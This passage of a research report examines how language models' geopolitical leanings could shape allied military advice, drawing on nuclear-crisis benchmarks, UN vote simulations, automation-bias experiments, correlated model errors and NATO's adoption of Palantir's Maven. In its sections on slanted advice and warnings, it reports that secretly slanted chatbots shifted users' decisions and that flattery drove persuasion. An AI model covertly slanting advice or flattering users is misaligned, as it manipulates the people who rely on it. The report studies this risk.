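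Some of the variation may be good advice. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that advises Pakistan more often than India to make a nuclear threat may reflect the two countries' doctrines. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the models' explanations and found that a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They do not call the differences between countries bias, because they have no neutral reference point. There is no correct answer, and they did not collect answers from human experts.

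The benchmark's questions have no correct answers, but the results show that a state's choice of model can change the advice it receives. Nuclear options made up 8% of ERNIE's recommendations for Britain and 22% of GLM's. Among the American models, the rate ranged from 9% for Llama to 15% for GPT-5.2. The results do not show that these differences come from what the developers or the suppliers' governments wanted.

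### Multiple choice and staff work

The models in both benchmarks could choose only from listed actions, whereas a staff officer can suggest others. The lists left out some options that an ally would probably consider early, such as consulting its partners, sending a private signal or asking for more information.

To test how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the nuclear prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. They rarely proposed anything entirely new and most often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. All 14 "None of the above" responses on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, so the high refusal rates in the table are partly due to a question that allowed only yes or no.

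The wording of the prompt affected the answers less than the country or the model did. The researchers added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers from 16% to 24% and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4 percentage points each, but had no significant effect on the other five models. All the prompts were in English, and the scenarios deliberately left out existing alliances, so a model advising France did not have to consider what NATO would do.

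### Changing only the endorser

Military staff also use models to assess other people's proposals. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether a proposal's backer affects the assessment. Four models rated two policies from 0 to 100, one to create a shared customs platform that simplifies export paperwork and one to create a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Each policy's text stayed the same except for a final sentence saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported it. In half the trials, the models also gave a short justification for their rating.

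The gap in the last column is the average score with American or EU support minus the average with Chinese or Russian support.

| Model | Answer requested | United States | European Union | China | Russia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 16 |
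| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 20 |

Asking a model to justify its score can change its advice. When asked only for a number, the three American models gave lower scores to policies that China or Russia supported, while DeepSeek treated all four backers about equally. When DeepSeek also had to give reasons, it marked down policies supported by China or Russia about as much as Claude did, while the gap in Gemini's scores shrank by nearly half.

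The scores also depended on the subject of the policy. For the customs platform, Claude scored Russian support only 1 point below American support and Chinese support 8 points below. For the cyberattack platform, the gaps grew to about 29 points for Russia and 27 for China. Gemini's gaps were large even for the customs platform, at 48.5 points for Russia and 27.5 for China.

It can be reasonable to rate a policy lower because of who backs it. The descriptions leave out who would run the platforms or hold the data, so the backer's name is the best available clue. A country also has good reason to hesitate before sharing reports of its weaknesses through a system that Russia supports. Chupilkin accepts that trust between states can matter, but objects that a model may add this judgement unasked and without showing how much it affected the assessment.

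American and EU support differed little, which is the most relevant result for relations between allies. The largest difference was under 4 points, and with numbers only, none of the differences was statistically significant. These models' answers distinguished the West from its rivals but showed little sign of favoring the United States over the EU. However, with only two policies and ten answers per combination, the experiment could have missed a small preference, and it did not include a policy on which the United States and Europe disagree.

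### Simulated votes and real ones

Unlike advice, predictions can sometimes be checked against a correct answer. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 66 draft resolutions that the UN Security Council failed to adopt between 2013 and 2024. They told each model to act as the representative of one of the five permanent members and to vote for, vote against or abstain. They then compared its votes with the real ones. The table shows the number of votes against, averaged over three runs and rounded.

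| Country | Real votes against | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Britain | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All four models portrayed the three Western members as much more agreeable than they were. The United States opposed 27 of the drafts, but the models predicted that it would oppose between 2 and 11. A small ally that used one of these models to predict the US vote would too often expect support. GPT-4o-mini also predicted far more opposition from Russia and China than there was, while Llama came close to Russia's real total.

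The two models that reason before answering did better overall than the four ordinary models. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the real votes, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 73 when playing the United States, compared with 65 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 60 for the best ordinary model. R1 was also the most accurate of the six for Britain, France and China. O3-mini was less consistent, and did worse than some ordinary models on Britain and France.

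The same models behaved quite differently in other tests. When asked which of two permanent members was more irresponsible, they tended to name Russia and the United States. When asked to rank all five members by their association with subjects such as terrorism or human rights, and to explain the ranking, they described the United States favourably in 26 of 28 combinations of model and subject. A ministry that wants to know how a model will treat an ally's proposals therefore has to test it on proposals of that kind.

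*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), a follow-up, expanded the collection to 722 records and tried to define an unbiased answer for every test. The simulated votes again overstated support from the three Western members in all four models. The models also slightly overestimated support from ten states that had held temporary seats, but these states showed no sharp division like the one between the Western powers and China and Russia.

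The new baselines are less convincing for questions of opinion. The researchers tested whether models ranked countries' contributions fairly by comparing them with a ranking based on real votes. That ranking moves a country up for supporting a draft and down for opposing one, whatever the draft contained. China often abstained or voted in favour, so it came first in most subjects, and any model that ranked it lower counted as biased against it. But blocking a bad resolution is arguably also a contribution.

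Another new test, by Choi and colleagues, has a similar problem. They told models that one member's veto had defeated a resolution, when in fact the Security Council had adopted it, and asked which member had most likely cast the veto. Mistral named Russia about 89% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues count any such answer as bias because nobody had voted against the resolution. But the models were asked to guess, and Russia and the United States did oppose the most failed drafts. With no other information, the best guess would be Russia every time.

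### Instructions that reduce escalation

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation themselves. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), they reran a wargame by Rivera and colleagues, who had found that all five models they tested tended to escalate suddenly. In the game, one model plays eight invented nations for 14 days and chooses from 27 kinds of action. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

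Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
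| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per game. Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had far less effect than telling it to think about avoiding escalation. Even with the most effective changes, the nations became more hostile over the 14 days, but the final day's score was about 40% lower.

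This is good evidence that a user can reduce a model's tendency to escalate with very little effort. It is weaker evidence that users can remove the differences between models, because Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten games per change. They acknowledge that in 2025 Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models even with the temperature set to 0.

The same help can also make one model more accurate and another less accurate. In their 2025 study, Choi and colleagues gave models real votes and speeches on similar resolutions and had them compare practice votes with the record. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points for Britain, Russia and China. Llama's fell by 18 points for Russia, and Qwen's did not improve for any country.

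A low temperature can reduce escalation in a model's advice, but it can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "no escalation" a probability of 55% and "nuclear threat" 45%. At a temperature of 1, an officer who asked the same question several times would probably see both answers. At a temperature near 0, the officer would see "no escalation" every time and might conclude that the model was certain.

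Advice that leads to less escalation is also not always better. The wargame did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter could write an effective instruction because they knew which tendency to correct. The coastal state's officer could just as easily tell a model to consider guns that can close a harbour, but only after noticing that the model had ranked them too low.

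## How advice from a shared model changes decisions

If a model ranks the coastal guns too low, it does no harm as long as the officer who reads the list ignores it. To measure how much people rely on advice, psychologists ask for a judgement, give the advice and then ask again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe decades of research on this "judge-advisor" arrangement, most of it with human advisers. A simple model treats the result as a weighted average:

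final judgement = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × advice

The weight *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

Suppose the coastal state's officer has 100 hours of drone flights to allocate and, without advice, would spend 20 of them watching missile launchers and the rest watching guns. The model recommends 80 hours for the launchers. If the officer gives that advice a weight of 0.3, the officer settles on 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80, or 38 hours. Without its supplier's priority, the model might have recommended 50 hours, and the officer would have settled on 29. The supplier's priority therefore added 30 hours to the model's recommendation and, at a weight of 0.3, nine hours to the officer's decision.

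All-or-nothing decisions respond less smoothly to advice. If the drone has to stay in one place all month, the officer sends it to the launchers only when their final figure passes 50 hours. In this example, that happens only if the officer gives the advice a weight above 0.5. At a lower weight, the advice still changes the officer's figure, but the drone goes where it would have gone anyway.

The formula assumes that people form their own view before they see the model's, but a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow the options long before a commander knows there was a choice. If an analyst, a staff officer and a commander each consult the same model in turn and give it a weight of 0.3, the analyst's original view makes up 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the final judgement. The model's view makes up the other 66%, although none of them relied on it heavily. The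 American search terms at Bad Aibling had their effect even earlier, because they selected messages before any analyst had read them.

A second adviser helps less if it has the same leaning as the first. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants act as city managers and revise a forecast after advice from one or two sources, which may be a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. If someone gives two AI advisers a weight of 0.25 each and both lean the same way, that leaning gets a total weight of 0.5.

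Real users may not calculate anything like a weighted average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied verbal recommendations from an opaque algorithm, such as "Over 21" or "Under 21", and concluded that people may not treat such advice as evidence of known strength. A ranked list of enemy units also gives advice without a stated probability, so *w* is best understood as a summary of how far the advice moved people, and it can differ between questions.

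### What makes people follow a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, France, Japan, China and Russia, relied on advice in a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After most answers, they saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

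Participants changed 23% of their answers. Among those advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more also recognise its limits.

People who were less skilled at the task also relied more on the AI. For each practice aircraft they identified correctly, people were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to switch after AI advice. They switched 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had tighter time limits and more hidden features and always came last, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested increased switching by 1.7 points.

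Switching can be reasonable. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

Trust in chatbots seems to start high and fall only when users see errors. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. One version always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Participants relied more on language models than on human advisers (83% compared with 65%), and a conversation persuaded them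 more than a bare statement of the answer did.

Commanders rarely get feedback about priorities. They may learn whether a launcher was where the model placed it, but they seldom find out whether using the drone on the launcher was better than using it on the guns. Users could therefore come to trust a model because it locates launchers accurately, and might then extend that trust to its rankings of targets.

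### Slanted advice and borrowed phrases

Questions about priorities often have no correct answer to discover. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money among four services. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some copies of the model to be liberal or conservative and left others neutral. The table shows how participants changed their budgets after talking to a model from the opposing side, in percentage points:

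| Participants | Model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were larger than chance would easily explain. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the experiment makes the comparison that the third condition for transmission requires. People did the same task with models that differed only in their leaning, and their decisions differed with that leaning.

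The experiment shows that this can happen, but it probably overstates an ordinary commercial model's effect. The slanted models had explicit instructions to take a side, the mayor's budget was imaginary, and Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect. Converting the changes into a value of *w* would also require knowing what split each model recommended.

The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different subjects. For example, the conservative model's answers included more about security and defence. A model's answers could favour missiles in the same way, by describing the possible damage from missiles in more detail than the damage from guns, without stating which matters more.

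The models also influenced people who only wanted information. In a second task, participants asked the models about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About four fifths began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Slanted models changed participants' opinions in five of the eight comparisons with the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no additional effect, because the supposedly neutral model had already moved participants from both parties in that direction.

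A model can also influence people who haven't asked it anything. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave. Some wrote alone, and others saw GPT-4o's suggestions for finishing their sentences. With suggestions, the model supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

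With suggestions, the Indian and American participants' essays became more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' natural style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', although both effects were small. A simple program could tell which country the writer of a leave request came from 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with them. With suggestions, descriptions of the festival of Diwali tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings instead of religious detail.

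There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people preferred. Three Indians who had suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, while none who wrote alone did. Among Indians, 54% of the 24 writers without suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of the 36 with them, but chance could easily explain the difference in groups this small.

Staff officers write threat assessments in software that could also suggest text. If it completes "the main threat to the harbour is" with "missile attack", the officer can reject the suggestion. But participants in one experiment accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, yet these produced about half of the final text. No experiment has yet tested the effect of such suggestions on intelligence reports.

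### Cadets and soldiers

Soldiers might rely on machines less than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for skill, trust in AI and other differences.

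Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the gap, but they could not test this directly. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but may not capture every difference in ability.

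Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The figure for cadets comes from 516 trials, nearly the total number of AI recommendations they should have received in the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). It therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real military targeting system, provides better evidence of distrust. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence that participants resisted the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. If allied officers behave similarly, a supplier's priorities may affect fewer decisions about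 strikes than the experiments with civilians suggest. Officers may be less cautious about advice on where to send a drone, because a mistake there is less obviously dangerous.

Both kinds of error can be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

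The aircraft task also leaves out the incentives officers face at work. A commentary from the Modern War Institute argues that commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI can say they used the best tool available. An officer might therefore doubt a ranking and still act on it. In the model, career risk raises *w* without changing what the officer believes.

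Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers of higher rank, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such decisions are closer to the concerns of an alliance council than an aircraft task is, but stated trust does not show how far an officer would change a decision after seeing a model's advice.

### Do warnings or expertise help?

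Noticing a model's slant did not seem to protect people from it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. This is weak evidence about whether warnings would help, because the researchers did not choose who noticed the bias, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

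The aircraft experiments came closer to testing a warning, because randomly chosen participants were told that the adviser was "still undergoing testing". Cadets who were told this switched answers about half as often as cadets who were told that the adviser had been tested extensively. The description made little difference to comparable members of the public. This suggests that a warning may work better on people with relevant training. However, the description concerned the adviser's accuracy, and none of these experiments warned people that an adviser might have another country's priorities.

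Skill at the task helped in the nine-country survey, and a strong background in AI seemed to help too. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced in some comparisons, though the evidence was weak. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the technique most closely associated with successful persuasion. A ministry can train its staff to identify aircraft, but training them to resist a chatbot's flattery would be harder.

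A model's explanations of its advice can increase or reduce misplaced reliance. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced resistance to the algorithm and encouraged users to evaluate its advice more thoughtfully. This helps when the advice is good, but it could also make a supplier's priority more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective explanations prompt users to check the advice independently, while overly simple or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. They also cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a model's accuracy may therefore make users less likely to catch its remaining errors.

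### When several allies ask the same model

Allies often compare their assessments so that one country's mistake does not mislead everyone. The benefit depends on how far their errors are independent. Suppose *n* allies each estimate a number, their errors have a variance of σ² (the average squared error after removing any constant bias), and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of the sum of their estimates contains *n* terms of σ², one for each ally, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², for the ways their errors move together. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

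variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of five independent estimates has one fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.6, that fraction rises to (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, so averaging all five reduces the variance only as much as averaging 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent estimates would. Adding allies hardly helps, because the limit at this correlation is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, independent estimates.

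A bias that all the allies share doesn't average out. If every estimate of the number of enemy launchers is six too high, the average is also six too high, whether five allies contribute or 32.

The weighted-advice model shows how a shared AI could create such a correlation. Suppose each ally's own estimate has a variance of 1, the allies' own errors are independent of each other and of the model's, and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.55. If the model is as accurate as an ally and gives everyone the same answer, the correlation between their final estimates is 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.6. The next table compares this with other arrangements:

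| Source of advice | Variance of one ally's estimate | Variance of the average of five |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| One shared model, as accurate as an ally | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Five models with independent errors, each as accurate as an ally | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| One shared model with a fifth of an ally's variance | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the shared model improves each ally's estimate but worsens the alliance's average. Each government could test the model separately, find that it helps, and adopt it without seeing the loss. The last row shows that a sufficiently accurate model avoids this problem. At this weight, the average improves if the model's variance is less than about 53% of an ally's. Real allies also share intelligence and training, so their errors are not fully independent even without the model, and sharing one reduces the diversity of their errors less than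 in the table.

### Errors that different models share

Buying from different suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

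The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as *r* in the variance formula. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well candidates' résumés matched job descriptions, and calculated correlations between the models' errors. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had an estimated correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, five models would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The estimated correlation may be too high, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings. If a person misjudged a candidate, every model that disagreed would appear to have made the same mistake.

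Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but more accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An alliance that replaces its models with the best ones available may therefore gain accuracy but make its models' errors less independent. Jensen and colleagues found large differences in models' crisis advice, but models that disagree about whether to escalate can still make the same factual error.

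Using one model to check another is also less reliable than it seems. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If a ministry asks a second AI to check its supplier's ranking, the two could agree because they share the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Similarly, if 20 allies each watch the threats at the top of a model's list, there could be some threats that none of them watches. But overlap can also result from accurate rankings. If all 20 rankings were perfect, they would be identical, and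 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

### A better adviser and worse joint decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each user's own judgement. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same group of candidates, and each can use its own ranking or the shared algorithm's. Under certain conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

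In a small example, two allies each have one drone, and there are three sites, worth 2, 1 and 0 points to watch. The allies choose in random order, each taking the highest site on its list that is still free. Each ally's staff rank the sites correctly half the time and otherwise put them in random order. The shared model ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise randomly.

The two allies can expect a total of about 2.54 points if both use their own staff, and 2.53 if both use the model. The model gives the first ally a better choice, but when the model's list is wrong, both allies follow it. With separate lists, the second ally has a chance to choose a valuable site that the first one missed. Even so, an ally that switched back to its own staff while the other kept using the model would lower its own expected result.

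The loss is tiny, and it disappears if the model is correct more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Allies can also coordinate their drones, while competing employers usually don't coordinate their hiring. The theorem is therefore a reason to test allies' decisions together, but not evidence that a shared model will usually harm them.

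### One source, several governments

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several intelligence services relied on the same human source. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had sought asylum in Germany and told its foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The BND passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and the claims also reached the CIA and British intelligence. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim about the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

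Curveball's claims about Iraqi mobile laboratories were false. In 2005, a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that he was a fabricator and that American assessments of the laboratories had relied almost entirely on him. Britain's Butler review had already found serious flaws in the reports on Iraqi biological agents that British intelligence received from a partner service. Much of the evidence behind several governments' apparent agreement came from one man. If four services' errors have a correlation of 0.95, their combined assessments are about as informative as 1.04 independent ones.

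Curveball's case shows how allies can mistake repetition for confirmation, although he passed on a false fact rather than a supplier's priority. Shared data was not the only cause of the failure, since many officials already believed that Iraq had biological weapons, and some in the CIA doubted him before the war. Investigators could eventually trace the reports to one person. Tracing two models' similar answers to the same web pages would be harder, especially if neither developer disclosed its training data.

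### Consultation with less time and a common picture

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) argues that AI could make it harder for allies to reach decisions. When enemy movements are detected faster, governments have less time to discuss them. NATO faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Analysts had expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. When the estimate fell to 14 days, they had only four days to decide. NATO responded partly by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. If allies do the same to keep up with AI, fewer people will have a chance to object to a model's ranking before someone acts on it.

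Allies may also trust the same system to different degrees. In a 2018 survey cited by Lin-Greenberg, 43% of people in Turkey and 40% in Poland said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 21% in Canada. Public opinion is only a rough guide to how officers behave, but unequal trust could make allies disagree even when they get the same advice. This may slow a decision, but it also keeps them from making all the same mistakes.

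Lin-Greenberg warns that flawed data from one member could spread through an alliance's operations. An enemy could insert false data through the ally with the weakest security, and the allies would then share an error that none of their governments had chosen.

A common assessment can also help allies agree and avoid misunderstandings. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.55, using the same model reduces the variance of the difference between two allies' estimates from 2 to about 0.4. The allies have less to argue about, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. For some purposes, agreement matters more than accuracy. Two units that use the same map reference for a boundary are less likely to fire on each other, even if the reference is slightly wrong.

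Lin-Greenberg describes how more than three dozen countries sent forces to NATO's mission in Afghanistan with computer networks that generally could not communicate with each other. As a result, the forces had no common picture for intelligence or for coordinating artillery, and information moved slowly between headquarters and troops. NATO negotiated intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which worked well enough to become the basis for a wider NATO network.

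That network let allies exchange information without having to accept a single ranking of priorities. A shared AI model could supply information alone or add a ranking to it. If every ally could see from the model where the guns near the coastal state's harbour were, the state would find it easier to ask for help. But if the model also ranked those guns fifth, the state's diplomats would have to win over governments that had all received the same advice to put four other priorities first.

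## What a user state can inspect, change or refuse

The coastal state's diplomats would have an easier job if their government had checked the model's ranking, changed it or declined the system before the other allies adopted it. European governments now face this kind of choice over Palantir's Maven Smart System, and they have made different decisions.

### Who relies on Maven

NATO's military headquarters began using Maven in 2025. In June 2026 the alliance announced that the system was ready for regular operational use in all its structures, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Adoption has been slower than the announcement suggests. At the end of November, Forces News reported that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's missions, could use Maven, while the rest of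 NATO was still waiting for it. Arnel David, the American colonel in charge of the rollout, said senior commanders support it but many officers of his rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

Poland signed its own contract with Palantir on 27 November 2026. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026) gives the price as roughly $300 million for five years. According to Jones's *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (2026), the five years begin only when Poland's cyber defence command implements the system, which will be called Saturn. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) names compatibility with NATO's systems as a key criterion in the choice.

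The Pentagon is a much larger Palantir customer than Poland. *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir’s Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025) reports that it raised its Maven contract from $480 million to $1.275 billion. A memorandum of 9 March 2026 made Maven a core programme with stable long-term funding, according to Militarnyi's *US Selects Palantir’s Maven AI System for Operations Planning*. Palantir therefore has a commercial reason to prioritise what the Pentagon wants, and American requirements have probably shaped much of what Poland will receive.

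Other governments want to do without Maven. *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar platform. France is developing a system called Arcadia with several suppliers. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European replacement within two years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* that the French president and the German chancellor promised in July to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point.

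### The platform and the models inside it

Maven is a platform that gathers data from drones, satellites, radars and intelligence reports, shows it on one screen and lets other programs work on it. Forces News compares it to a smartphone on which users can install apps from many sources. Some of those apps are AI models that recognise vehicles in images, and others are language models that summarise reports or rank targets.

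Two armed forces can therefore both use Maven and get advice from different models. The slides from NATO's headquarters listed Mistral Small and Llama. US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, according to a War on the Rocks article quoted in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). The Polish ministry's statement, as Weeks quotes it, does not name the models that Saturn will use. Poland would learn little about a different language model in its own version from a test of the Pentagon's, although both versions might share Palantir's default categories.

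A state that finds an unwanted priority in its system needs to know whether it comes from the platform or a model, because the repairs differ. It can find out by changing one at a time. The table gives invented figures for how often the coastal state's system ranks missile launchers above coastal guns.

| | Supplier's categories | State's own categories |
|---|---|---|
| First language model | 80% | 50% |
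| Second language model | 75% | 45% |

Changing the categories lowers the figure by 30 percentage points with either model, while changing the model lowers it by only 5. This state should therefore rewrite its categories before it pays for another model. The fourth combination is worth running even when the results of the first three look clear, because new categories might help with one model but not the other.

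None of these accounts of NATO's rollout and Poland's purchase mentions such a trial, or any other test of whether Maven passes one ally's priorities to another. NATO or a member's armed forces may have run one in secret. The public evidence on Maven so far covers who has bought it, what it can do and who controls it.

### When the supplier's policy changes after the sale

Before buying a system, a government can compare the supplier's principles with its own, but the supplier may change its principles during the contract. ICDS argues that this has happened with American military AI. European buyers had counted on principles that the allies agreed largely under American leadership, but the second Trump administration dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. One presidential memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced AI faster and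 for the government to protect models from Chinese influence. ICDS finds the gap between the allies especially visible in arms control.

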